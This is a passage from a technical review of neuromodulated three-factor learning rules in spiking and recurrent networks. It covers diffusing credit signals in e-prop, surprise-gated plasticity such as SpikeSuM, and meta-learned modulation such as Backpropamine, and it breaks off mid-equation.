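Chemicals that leak into the space between cells also reach neurons not connected to the source. In *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) tested whether this imprecise signal could help e-prop when few neurons receive direct feedback. The work appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *PNAS* in September.

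They placed spiking neurons on a square grid and connected mostly nearby ones, so that about 10 percent of all possible recurrent connections existed. Only 10 percent of the possible connections to the outputs existed, and feedback followed the same sparse pattern. Each neuron $i$ received a total credit signal

$$C_i^t = C_i^{t,\text{direct}} + \frac{k}{9}\sum_{l\in N(i)} C_l^{t-1}$$

where $N(i)$ contains the neuron's own position and the eight around it. At every step, a fraction $k = 0.75$ of the chemical survives and spreads evenly over these nine positions. A release of 1 at one neuron therefore becomes 0.083 at each of nine positions after one step. The total credit signal then multiplies the usual e-prop trace.

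Barretto-Bittar and colleagues used three tasks and averaged 20 runs for each:

- In pattern generation, 400 neurons without adaptation learned to produce a 2-second curve made of five sine waves, with feedback at every step.
- In delayed match-to-sample, 50 ordinary and 50 adapting neurons compared two cues separated by 700 milliseconds.
- In cue accumulation, a network of the same size had to report which side had shown more of seven cues, after a delay of 1 second.

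In the last two tasks, feedback arrived only during the final decision. Diffusion improved e-prop on all three tasks and narrowed, but did not close, the gap to BPTT. The results were similar when $k$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9.

Despite the paper's title, diffusion mainly helps with spatial credit assignment. Each time step lasts 1 millisecond, so with $k = 0.75$ half of the chemical is gone in less than 3 milliseconds. In the two memory tasks, the traces of the adapting neurons bridge the delay, with time constants of 1.4 and 2 seconds. Diffusion carries the chemical to neurons that lie between those receiving direct feedback. If one neuron in ten receives direct feedback, more than 90 percent of positions have such a neuron within two grid steps.

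With local wiring, a neuron's neighbours are often the neurons it influences, so the diffusing signal could roughly substitute for the term that e-prop drops. But the signal ignores the sign of the connection, so a neuron that inhibits its neighbour may receive credit in the wrong direction. Diffusion helped about as much in randomly wired networks, where neighbours are no more likely to be connected than other neurons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving every neuron some task-related signal to which its weights can adapt. The experiments compare diffusion only with BPTT and ordinary e-prop. Testing one shared signal, or random feedback to every neuron, would show how much the signal's location matters.

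### Larger networks

Most e-prop studies have used between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* describes a version for larger networks that updates a synapse only when a spike passes through it. At three spikes per second, a typical rate for cortical neurons, a synapse goes about 3,000 simulation steps of 0.1 milliseconds between spikes, so almost all the computation spent updating it at every step is wasted.

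In the event-driven version, each neuron stores its recent learning signals and values of $\psi$. When a spike arrives, the synapse uses the values stored since the previous spike to compute the updates it skipped. On two of the original tasks, this version at first matched the step-by-step one almost exactly. Tiny rounding differences later caused some neurons to fire in one simulation and not in the other, but learning succeeded in both.

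The same study made the rule more biologically realistic by letting every spike change the weights, adding delays to signals between the recurrent and output neurons, and no longer resetting the neurons between examples. On N-MNIST, the modified rule learned as well as the original. In the study's version of pattern generation, a standard task, training the output connections alone was enough, so success there is weak evidence that a rule assigns credit to recurrent connections.

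The simulations ran efficiently with up to 2 million neurons and 10,000 incoming recurrent connections per neuron. These runs measured the speed of the plasticity calculations, and no network of that size learned a task. The neurons fired at random regardless of their inputs, which kept activity comparable between network sizes.

In *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation*, Tang and Xie (2026) trained a network of about 10,000 spiking neurons in three recurrent layers. It reached 97.1 percent accuracy on MNIST without backpropagation through time or surrogate gradients. The eligibility trace is a decaying record of coincident spikes, and a small group of modulatory units in each layer controls the weight changes.

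Tang and Xie's third factor carries less information than the design suggests, because the rule averages the feedback over the whole layer before it reaches the modulatory units. According to the published equations, each layer therefore receives a single number at a time, and each neuron responds to it with its own fixed random sensitivity, as in a Type 2 rule. The output connections learn separately, from the classification error. Because thousands of neurons feed the outputs, these connections may account for most of the learning, and Tang and Xie did not test a network with frozen recurrent weights. The result shows that a large recurrent network can remain stable while its weights change, but it does not show that the modulatory signal made the recurrent layers useful.

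Pes and colleagues trained deeper networks by replacing the feedback from the output with a comparison within each layer. In their method, Traces Propagation, the network processes the input and the correct label with the same weights, and each neuron keeps a trace of its activity for both. Every layer then adjusts its weights so that the trace of an input resembles the traces of labels from its own class and differs from those of other classes. The method doesn't need a feedback matrix for each layer, but the comparison requires at least two examples at once, so the network can't learn from single examples as they arrive.

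On SHD, the recurrent network reached 81.8 percent, slightly above e-prop. In a nine-layer convolutional network, the method reached 98.2 percent on recordings of hand gestures, compared with 98.6 percent for BPTT, and 71.4 percent on moving versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 76.4 percent for BPTT. Spatial credit assignment is harder in these tests than in the usual e-prop tasks, but temporal credit assignment is easier because each recording lasts only 10 or 20 time steps.

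### Learning on neuromorphic chips

Three-factor learning ran on neuromorphic hardware before e-prop. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* (2018) addressed the delayed-reward problem that Izhikevich had simulated, using SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small processors. Eligibility traces made it unnecessary to search a full record of past spikes whenever a reward arrived.

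Researchers have since adapted e-prop to several chips. One group used it for pattern generation and evidence accumulation on the first SpiNNaker system. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* (2022) moved the rule to that system's successor and used it to train a network to recognise spoken commands. ReckOn, a chip smaller than a square millimetre, learned to accumulate evidence and recognise spoken digits. According to the event-driven study, none of these projects exactly reproduced the original results, and only the SpiNNaker 2 project explicitly compared learning performance. Some also simplified the rule to fit the hardware.

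*Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* (2025) used a related rule, natural e-prop, with chips that store weights in the physical state of a material. Earlier training on similar movements let the network learn a new robot arm movement from a single example.

Adapting a trained network may also be more realistic on small devices than training one from scratch. Pes and colleagues simulated this with a speech recogniser whose training had excluded one speaker, and it recognised 81.6 percent of that person's commands. Adapting it with one recording of each word raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and using all the available recordings raised it by almost 16. A network trained from random weights on the same recordings reached only about 13 percent. Adaptation also lowered accuracy on the general test set from about 80 to 75 percent.

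Bellec and colleagues argued in 2020 that neuromorphic hardware could not run BPTT. Since then, researchers have run EventProp on the BrainScaleS and SpiNNaker 2 chips. This method calculates exact gradients for spiking networks and saves memory by storing information only at spike times. It still passes errors backwards after the sequence has ended, so e-prop keeps its advantage for devices that have to learn without interruption.

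## Surprise and acetylcholine as signals for when to learn

In e-prop, the learning signal determines which way each weight should move. A third factor can also control when or where weights change at all. An update of this kind has the form

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,g(t)\,u_{ij}$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the change that some other rule proposes and the gate $g$ is never negative. A gate of 0 stops learning and a gate of 5 makes it five times faster, but no gate can reverse a change. Neurons A and B in the small network at the start needed changes in opposite directions, so a gate shared by both would still leave the spatial credit assignment to $u_{ij}$.

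A gate can still influence what a network learns, because it gives some experiences more weight than others. As with reward-modulated STDP, the average change is $E[g]\,E[u] + \text{Cov}(g,u)$, where $g$ is the gate and $u$ is the proposed change. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the gate affects only the speed of learning. Surprise is usually related to the proposed changes, because surprising events are the ones the network predicts badly.

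### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Yu and Dayan set out the best-known theory of such gates in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005), developing their earlier proposal in *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (2002). In their theory, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, which is unreliability the animal already knows about, such as a weather forecast's usual rate of error. Noradrenaline, in the theory, signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when the forecast suddenly becomes much less reliable.

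Yu and Dayan illustrate this with a simulated attention task. On each trial, several coloured arrows point left or right, then a target appears on one side. One colour predicts the side with a fixed reliability, and the others are irrelevant. The experimenter occasionally changes the relevant colour and its reliability without warning.

In the model, the acetylcholine level (ACh) is the estimated probability that the relevant arrow points the wrong way. The noradrenaline level (NE) is the estimated probability that the model is following the wrong colour. When the arrow it follows turns out to be wrong, there are two possible explanations. If the colour is still relevant, such a mistake has a probability of ACh. If it is not, the arrow is wrong half of the time by chance. A change of colour is the likelier explanation if

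$$0.5 \times \text{NE} > \text{ACh} \times (1-\text{NE}), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \text{NE} > \frac{\text{ACh}}{0.5+\text{ACh}}$$

The threshold is about 0.02 for a cue that is wrong 1 percent of the time, so a slight suspicion is enough to cross it. It rises to 0.375 for a cue that is wrong 30 percent of the time.

Halving noradrenaline made the model keep relying on the old colour and treat its growing number of mistakes as ordinary unreliability. Halving acetylcholine caused frequent false alarms, because chance mistakes looked like changes. Reducing both did less harm than reducing either one alone, since the threshold fell along with the signal. Yu and Dayan cite a similar pattern in animals, where a drug that lowers noradrenaline eased learning deficits after damage to the acetylcholine system. They also cite evidence that rats given idazoxan, which raises noradrenaline, adapted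 faster when the useful cues in a maze changed from spatial to visual.

A 2016 drug study in people, described in Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*, reached broadly similar conclusions. It linked noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes, and acetylcholine to deciding whether an odd event reflects chance or a new context. Dayan co-authored the study, so its support is not fully independent.

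The theory's categories are less distinct in practice. Yu and Dayan acknowledge that an animal can come to expect changes after experiencing enough of them. Dayan and Yu extended the theory in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts* because noradrenaline neurons also respond briefly to familiar stimuli in well-learned tasks. Acetylcholine can also do more than gate learning. In hippocampal slices, it turned synaptic strengthening into weakening.

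The model has no synapses. It estimates the reliability of one colour at a time, and each new outcome changes the estimate less as trials in the current context accumulate. When the model detects a change, it restarts the trial count, so the next few outcomes have a large effect. But noradrenaline does not indicate which colour has become relevant. The model has to infer that from the trials that follow, which is the credit assignment part of the task.

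### How much a surprising event should count

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, derived a gate from probability theory. They assume that observations follow a stable pattern, which has a probability $p$ of being replaced by a new one at each step. After each observation, the best new belief is a mixture of two others:

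$$\text{new belief} = (1-\gamma) \times \text{integrated belief} + \gamma \times \text{reset belief}$$

The integrated belief combines the new observation with all the old evidence. The reset belief discards the old evidence and starts again from the new observation and the prior, which is the belief held before any observations. The mixing weight is

$$\gamma = \frac{mS}{1+mS}, \qquad m = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{P(\text{observation under the prior})}{P(\text{observation under the current belief})}$$

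$S$ is the Bayes-factor surprise, and $\gamma$ is the probability that the pattern has just changed.

Suppose a friend's last nine arrivals at a café averaged 20 minutes past the hour, and today she arrives at 10 past. The integrated estimate is the average of all ten arrivals, 19 minutes past. If the prior is so vague that a reset simply adopts today's time, the reset estimate is 10 past. How surprising her arrival is depends on how much her times usually vary. With $p = 0.1$, $m$ is 1/9, which gives these results:

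| Surprise $S$ | $\gamma$ | New estimate (minutes past) | Share of the 10-minute gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 18.9 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 18.1 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.69 | 12.8 | 72% |

Even with $\gamma = 0$, the estimate would close a tenth of the gap, so $\gamma$ is not the step size, although it is sometimes called a learning rate.

This measure also differs from rarity. If an event is equally improbable under the current belief and the prior, it is no evidence of a change, so $S$ is 1 and $\gamma$ stays at $p$, however rare the event is.

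Whether surprise should speed up or slow down learning depends on what kind of world the learner assumes. If odd observations are usually one-off outliers, such as a day when the friend got a lift, the best response is to ignore them. Liakoni and colleagues found that the same formula for $\gamma$ applies in this case, but it mixes the integrated belief with the old one. With $S = 20$, the estimate would move only to 19.7 minutes past instead of 12.8.

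The exact calculation needs more memory with every observation, so Liakoni and colleagues developed three approximations. The simplest, VarSMiLe, multiplies the weight of the old evidence by $1-\gamma$ and adds the new observation at full weight. At $\gamma = 0.69$, the nine earlier arrivals would count as 2.8 arrivals, and today's arrival would make up 26 percent of the total. Surprise controls how much old evidence is forgotten, and the designer can tune $m$ to make the forgetting stronger. Liakoni and colleagues suggest that a three-factor rule could implement VarSMiLe.

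In simulations, the algorithms had to track an average that occasionally jumped. An algorithm with a constant rate of forgetting could adapt quickly after a jump or settle on an accurate estimate between jumps, but not both. VarSMiLe was among the three approximate methods with the smallest worst-case errors across 30 combinations of noise and change probability. However, the algorithms were tuned to each environment or given the true change probability. In one low-noise test, all of them did much worse when changes were more frequent than assumed.

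### A surprise signal made from spikes

These algorithms estimate an average or a few probabilities, so they have no hidden neurons to assign credit to. *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* (Barry and Gerstner, 2024) introduces SpikeSuM, a spiking network that computes its own surprise signal and uses it to gate synaptic changes.

The network watches a sequence of images, each shown for 100 milliseconds. In the main test there are 16 images, and each can be followed by any of four others with equal probability. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that these transitions are replaced by a new set. The network has to learn which images to expect next, without any reward or any cue that the transitions have changed.

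One group of input neurons represents the current image, and another, the buffer, represents the previous one. Both connect to a layer of prediction-error neurons with two populations. The prediction from the buffer excites the first population and the current image inhibits it, so it fires when an expected image does not appear. The second population is wired the opposite way, so it fires when an unexpected image appears. If the prediction matches the observation, excitation and inhibition cancel.

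Other neurons add up the activity of both populations and smooth it over time. The result, $\bar A$, goes to a nucleus deep in the model brain, which broadcasts the third factor to every plastic synapse:

$$G = \eta_1\tanh(\bar A) + \eta_2\tanh(\bar A)\,\Theta(\bar A-\theta)$$

$\Theta$ is 1 if the activity exceeds the threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The first term allows slow learning all the time, and the second adds fast learning after a surprise. With one published setting ($\eta_1 = 0.00001$, $\eta_2 = 0.005$ and $\theta = 0.45$), raising the activity from 0.4 to 0.5 makes the third factor about 600 times larger. Following Yu and Dayan, Barry and Gerstner suggest that acetylcholine could provide the slow term and noradrenaline the fast one, but they don't commit to particular chemicals.

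In the first population, the connection from buffer neuron $j$ to error neuron $i$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\,G\,h_i\,\bar x_j$$

where $\bar x_j$ is a smoothed record of the buffer neuron's spikes and $h_i$ is the error neuron's input potential, roughly prediction minus observation. If the prediction was too strong, $h_i$ is positive and the connection weakens. The second population has a matching rule for its inhibitory connections.

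This is gradient descent on the sum of the squared errors $h_i^2$, with $G$ as the learning rate. $G$ is never negative and is the same for every synapse, so it doesn't assign credit among them. Credit assignment comes from the error neurons, each of which directly compares a prediction with an observation. Fixed connections from the current image supply a target for every neuron, so the network avoids the problem of assigning credit to hidden neurons. Barry and Gerstner leave open whether a standard three-factor rule would still be enough if a recurrent network replaced the buffer.

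### Why the threshold matters

Barry and Gerstner compared three versions of the third factor, each with optimised settings, on sequences of 10,000 images:

| Third factor | Learning after a rule switch |
|---|---|
| Constant, $\eta_1$ | Settles quickly, but with a high error |
| Simple modulation, $\eta_1\tanh(\bar A)$ | Becomes fairly accurate, but adapts more slowly |
| SpikeSuM, with the threshold term | Adapts fastest and reaches the lowest error |

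After a switch, SpikeSuM's predictions included a new transition after a single presentation. Its average error was only slightly higher than those of VarSMiLe and a Bayesian change-detection algorithm. The comparison with the simpler versions slightly favours SpikeSuM, because its third factor has three adjustable settings and theirs have one. Barry and Gerstner also tuned SpikeSuM separately for each version of the task.

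A calculation suggests why the threshold helps. If four images are equally likely, a well-trained network predicts each with a strength of 0.25. The image that appears exceeds its prediction by 0.75 and the other three fall short by 0.25 each, so the errors add up to 1.5 even though the rule hasn't changed. If the rule switches and an unpredicted image appears, the total is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.

| Possible next images | Total error under the learned rule | Total error at a new transition |
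|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

With four possible successors, a rule switch therefore raises the total error by only a third. The threshold turns this small difference into a large change in the learning rate, but it has to lie between the two error values, and the lower one depends on the task.

The gate also biases what the network learns. Suppose one transition has a probability of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each. If the rarer transitions double the learning rate, the predictions settle at 0.7/1.3 = 0.54 for the common transition and 0.2/1.3 = 0.15 for each of the others. This distortion is caused by the covariance between the gate and the weight changes, and it disappears if all possible transitions are equally likely, as they were in the main tests.

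An adaptive optimiser, which adjusts each weight's learning rate automatically, would probably not replace this signal. Adam, for example, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's usual size. If a gradient jumps from a steady 0.1 to a steady 1, Adam's step grows about fivefold within 20 updates, then shrinks back over the next few thousand. In ordinary gradient descent, the step would grow tenfold immediately. Adam thus dampens the large errors that SpikeSuM amplifies. The main experiments do not include an adaptive optimiser, so this is untested. A more demanding comparison would be an ordinary network that raises its learning rate whenever its loss crosses a threshold.

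Barry and Gerstner also asked 85 people to report their surprise while watching similar sequences. For 60 of them, the rule changed after 150 of the 200 images, and their reported surprise rose sharply. The model's signal correlated with the average reports at 0.76 in this group and 0.84 in the group whose rule did not change. This supports $\bar A$ as a measure of surprise, but the experiment did not measure whether surprise made people learn faster.

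### Sending surprise to a different module

When a network learns quickly after a surprise, the new rule overwrites the old one, which is a problem if the old rule may return. This overwriting is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what a network learned from earlier ones.

Barry and Gerstner built a network of several SpikeSuM modules. All modules predict the next image, and a selector circuit chooses the one with the smallest prediction error. The selector suppresses the third factor in the others, so only the best predictor learns. Connections in the selector strengthen while a module is in use, so a large error counts more heavily against an experienced module than an empty one. An empty module therefore tends to learn a new rule.

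In a test with five modules and four recurring rules, the network learned each rule in a separate module and left the fifth unused. When a known rule returned, the error rose only briefly before the network switched to the right module. The selector occasionally switched by mistake but corrected itself almost immediately.

Surprise now has the opposite effect on an individual module. Small errors refine its predictions, while large ones make it lose the competition and stop learning, which protects its memory. The competition assigns credit between modules, and the error neurons assign it within the winning module.

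Learned rules are no longer protected once there are more rules than modules, because every module then keeps relearning. Switching also becomes unreliable if the network uses settings for four possible successors on a task with two, or vice versa. This is consistent with the fact that ordinary prediction errors depend on the number of successors.

### Diffusing chemicals and separate regions

A chemical can also protect memories by restricting learning to one part of a network. Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, simulated chemicals that spread through a network and modulated learning wherever they were present. Different groups of neurons and connections learned different subtasks, which eliminated forgetting on a simple diagnostic problem. Diffusion determined where learning happened in this model,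 whereas Barretto-Bittar and colleagues used it to spread credit signals.

The chemical's concentration at a connection does not indicate whether the weight should rise or fall, so another rule must assign credit within each region. The separation between regions must also be nearly complete. If the concentration in the old task's region is 1 percent of its normal level, 1,000 updates of a given size still move the weights there as far as 10 ungated ones. The demonstration used a small problem. Larger tasks may need to share features between regions, which strict separation would prevent.

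An adaptive optimiser offers no such protection, because it responds to the gradients of the current task whether or not a weight stores something useful from an earlier one. It can also cancel the gate's effect. If a constant concentration of 0.1 multiplies every gradient of a weight, Adam divides by a typical gradient that is also ten times smaller, so the step barely changes. The gate therefore has to multiply the step after Adam has computed it.

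A stronger competitor is a method that estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_i$ is the estimated importance of weight $i$ to the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights are protected. This protects individual weights without dividing the network into regions. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (2025), a review of neuromodulation in continual learning, notes that such methods preserve earlier learning very well in supervised image classification but are largely unexplored in other real-world settings.

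A case study in the review combines dopamine-like reward signals with noradrenaline-like flexibility. It reports better performance on a Go/No-Go task, in which the network must respond to some stimuli but not others. This task is a much easier test than learning a long series of tasks without forgetting.

### Context that changes the connections themselves

In the methods above, the gate affects only learning. In *Volume Transmission Implements Context Factorization to Target Online Credit Assignment* (Bull et al., 2025), neuromodulators also alter a recurrent network's effective connections. They act through volume transmission, the spread of chemicals through the space between cells. The network controls their release, and the resulting concentrations scale different components of its connectivity.

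The gating of learning then follows from the chain rule. Suppose the effective connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is a sum of components, one for each chemical $k$, weighted by the concentrations $c_k$:

$$w_{ij} = \sum_k c_k\,W^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W^k_{ij}} = c_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

If two chemicals have concentrations of 0.9 and 0.1, the first chemical's component has nine times as much influence on the connection as the second's and receives nine times the update. A component whose chemical has a concentration of zero doesn't affect the output or change. Bull and colleagues call this context factorisation, because the concentrations represent the context and select the components that suit it.

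The concentration supplies only the factor $c_k$. The other factor, $\partial L/\partial w_{ij}$, still has to come from backpropagation or an approximation of it. The gate limits which weights receive credit, but it contains no information about how each of them affected the outcome.

Bull and colleagues report that their networks beat the baselines at combining learned parts in new ways on sequence tasks and were less sensitive to training settings. When trained on many tasks, the networks developed modules, and some chemicals changed slowly enough to encode the current task. These results support the idea that chemical context helps a network reuse what it has learned. Showing that it also prevents forgetting would require training on one task after another and then retesting the earlier ones.

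An adaptive optimiser could not provide the same benefit, because it changes only the size of the updates, whereas the concentrations also change how the network processes its input. An ordinary recurrent network with multiplicative gates is a closer alternative. Bull and colleagues found that multiplicative gating affects a network's dynamics differently from adding a context signal to its input.

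## Modulatory signals that the network learns to produce

The networks of Bull and colleagues control the chemicals that scale their own connections. A network can also control the third factor of its own learning rule. In most of the rules described so far, a designer decided in advance what this signal would carry, such as a reward prediction error or surprise. The signal can instead be an output of the network, with optimisation determining when it should be high, low or negative.

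This approach is a form of meta-learning with two loops. The inner loop is a single episode, such as a search for food in a maze where the food has just moved. The plastic part of each weight starts at zero and changes through a three-factor rule as the network acts. The outer loop runs over thousands of episodes, and between them gradient descent or an evolutionary algorithm adjusts everything that stays fixed within an episode, including the plasticity of each connection and the weights that produce the modulatory signal.

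### Fixed and plastic weights in Backpropamine

The first outer loops used evolution, which produced working networks with modulated plasticity but only up to a few hundred connections. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, wrote the plasticity rule in a form that has derivatives, so that gradient descent could replace evolution. Each weight has a fixed part $w_{ij}$ and a plastic part $\alpha_{ij}H_{ij}$:

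$$y_i(t) = \tanh\Big(\sum_j \big(w_{ij} + \alpha_{ij}H_{ij}(t)\big)\,y_j(t-1)\Big)$$

$H_{ij}$ is a record of joint activity, and $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how strongly and in which direction that record affects the weight. In the simple version of the rule, the record changes by

$$H_{ij}(t+1) = \mathrm{clip}\big(H_{ij}(t) + M(t)\,y_j(t-1)\,y_i(t)\big)$$

where $M(t)$ is an output of the network, between −1 and +1, and the clip function keeps $H_{ij}$ in the same range. In the retroactive version, $M$ multiplies an eligibility trace instead:

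$$e_{ij}(t+1) = (1-\eta)\,e_{ij}(t) + \eta\,y_j(t-1)\,y_i(t), \qquad H_{ij}(t+1) = \mathrm{clip}\big(H_{ij}(t) + M(t)\,e_{ij}(t)\big)$$

Neurons A and B from the small network at the start show what $\alpha$ contributes. Both had an input of 1 and an activity of 0.5, and backpropagation changed A's input weight by +0.2 and B's by −0.1. With a shared signal of $M = 0.2$, the record $H$ grows by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 at both connections. If $\alpha$ is +2 for A and −1 for B, the weights change by +0.2 and −0.1, as under backpropagation. The outer loop can therefore store in $\alpha$ the information that backpropagation sends back through the outgoing weights, as long as those weights stay roughly the same during the episode.

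### Cues, mazes and words

Miconi and colleagues first tested the rule on learning which cue predicts reward. Each episode had four new random cues of 20 bits, one of which was the target. In each trial, the network saw two cues in succession and had to report whether the target was among them, for a reward of +1 or −1. It had about 15 trials to identify the target. Recurrent networks of 200 neurons learned the task with either version of modulated plasticity. They failed with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity, even though they also received the reward as an ordinary input.

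The advantage of modulation depended on the cues. When the same four simple cues appeared in every episode, unmodulated plasticity also succeeded, though somewhat more slowly. Modulation may therefore help most when a network has to memorise unfamiliar patterns along with their value.

In the second task, an agent controlled by a network of 100 neurons searched a small maze for an invisible reward. The reward stayed in one place throughout each 200-step episode, and the agent reappeared at a random location each time it found the reward. Modulated networks again collected more reward than networks with unmodulated plasticity.

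The third task was predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. All the models were LSTMs with matched numbers of trainable parameters.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 104.3 |
| With unmodulated plasticity | 103.8 |
| With simple modulation | 102.7 |
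| With retroactive modulation | 102.5 |
| Large LSTM | 62.5 |
| Large LSTM with simple modulation | 61.4 |

The gains were consistent between runs but less than 2 percent, and the difference between the two kinds of modulation was not statistically significant. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in leading language models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It showed that gradient descent could train a plastic network with 24 million parameters, whereas earlier networks trained by evolution had hundreds of connections.

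The learned signals did not look like a reward prediction error. In the cue task, $M$ responded to reward in a complicated way that differed from run to run. In one run it tended to be negative after a positive reward, and in another it did the opposite. The equations allow this because reversing the sign of $M$ and every $\alpha$ leaves all the effective weights unchanged. The sign of a learned modulatory signal can therefore be interpreted only together with the signs of the plasticity coefficients.

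### Learning from one example with spikes

Schmidgall and Hays (2023), in *Meta-SpikePropamine*, applied the same approach to spiking networks, using spike-timing-dependent plasticity in the inner loop and backpropagation through time in the outer one. One network has plastic synapses, and a second network with fixed synapses produces the modulatory signals. Strengthening and weakening have separate traces, as He and colleagues found in the cortex:

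$$\Delta w_{ij} = M^+_j\,e^+_{ij} + M^-_j\,e^-_{ij}$$

Each sending neuron $j$ has its own pair of signals, which all its outgoing plastic connections share. So the signals can pick out the inputs that matter, but they don't distinguish between the hidden neurons that receive those inputs. The plasticity coefficients, which the outer loop sets separately for each synapse, can make that distinction.

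The first task was a five-cue version of the left-or-right cue task that Bellec and colleagues had used to test e-prop. Of the twenty input neurons, five carried left cues, five carried right cues, five carried the signal to decide, and five carried only noise. Schmidgall and Hays shuffled these roles before every episode. There are about 12 billion possible assignments, so the outer loop could not prepare the network for each one. The network received one training trial for each side, and after each trial the modulatory network received the correct answer. On the test trial that followed, the plastic network chose the correct side 95.6 percent of the time.

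In the second task, the network saw one handwritten character for 20 milliseconds and then five others, and had to respond most strongly to the one of the same kind. Its error rate on new characters was 20.4 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for a version of e-prop with a meta-learned learning signal. Four people tested informally were wrong about 15 percent of the time. A network without plasticity performed at chance, with an error rate of 80 percent.

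These results required much more training in the outer loop than in the inner one. The character network learned from a single example after 512,000 trials (2,000 outer updates of 256 trials each). A convolutional network also processed the images before they reached the plastic synapses. The comparison with a non-plastic network shows that the task requires some form of memory. However, the non-plastic network had no recurrent connections in its hidden layer to hold the first character as ongoing activity, so a recurrent network would have been a more informative control.

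### A walking robot that changes its weights

*Synaptic Motor Adaptation* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2023) used learned modulation to help a simulated four-legged robot adapt to changes in its body and surroundings. The standard method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, estimates conditions such as friction and motor strength and gives the estimate to the controller as an extra input. Its method instead converts the estimate into two sets of neuron-specific modulatory signals, one for strengthening and one for weakening, which change the weights in one layer of the controller.

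Training had two phases. First, a network produced the modulatory signals from exact information about the simulation, which a real robot would not have. A second network then learned to approximate those signals from the robot's own sensors. These are the rewards the controllers earned, with higher numbers being better:

| Condition | Fixed weights | Plastic, without SMA | RMA | SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
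| No changes | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Rough terrain | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Motor strength | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Joint stiffness | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Joint damping | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Friction | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

Plasticity without SMA was hardly better than fixed weights, so the gain came from adding the learned modulation. But SMA clearly beat RMA only when motor strength changed. In the other conditions, using the information to change the weights worked about as well as giving it to the controller as an input.

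The network also failed to learn when to stop changing its weights. When the robot walked for longer than its training episodes, the weights became unstable. Schmidgall and Hays therefore multiplied every update by a hand-designed gating factor, $\exp(1/t) - 1$, which falls from about 1.7 at the first step to 0.01 at the hundredth. They suspect the instability arose because the outer loop passed errors back through only 30 time steps and so could not account for damage that appeared later.

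### Credit for items that are not present

Miconi and Kay (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, trained recurrent networks that generate their own modulatory signals to learn a hidden ranking. In each episode, the network received pairs of new random items, chose one item from each pair, and received feedback on whether its choice ranked higher. The first 20 trials contained only neighbours in the ranking, such as A and B or B and C. The last 10 could contain any pair, including items that had not appeared together before.

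After 30,000 episodes, most networks ranked the new pairs well. Like monkeys and people, they did better on items far apart in the ranking than on the neighbouring pairs they had practised. The networks could also join two lists, which the outer loop had not trained them to do. After learning A > B > C > D and E > F > G > H separately, a network was shown D and E together four times and then correctly ranked pairs such as B and G.

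This is a hard credit assignment problem for a Hebbian rule. Learning that D outranks E should raise A, B and C relative to F, G and H, but none of these six items is on the screen, so we would expect their neurons to be silent and their connections to stay the same. The successful networks reactivated items from earlier trials in a recoded form, and these items then took part in the joint activity that the modulatory signal converts into weight changes. Networks that did not do this could rank items within one list but could not link two lists. In this case, the recurrent activity determined which connections received credit, and a single broadcast number was enough to change them.

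Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, applied the approach to feedforward networks, which are easier to analyse. A separate control network receives the activity of the last hidden layer and a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one, and outputs a single modulatory number. The networks learned rankings and groupings and generalised to longer problems than they had trained on. Comparisons with related models suggested that meta-learning, Hebbian plasticity and self-generated modulation were all essential.

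### Learning the rule itself

The outer loop in these systems adjusts thousands of connections individually. Maoutsa (2025), in *Meta-learning three-factor plasticity rules for structured credit assignment with sparse feedback*, instead searches for one rule that every recurrent synapse shares. The third factor is an ordinary reward prediction error, which arrives only at the end of a trial. What the outer loop learns is how activity builds up the eligibility trace:

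$$\frac{de_{ij}}{dt} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\sum_{l=0}^{5}\theta_{kl}\,(r_j)^k\,(\bar x_i - x_i)^l - \frac{e_{ij}}{\tau_e}$$

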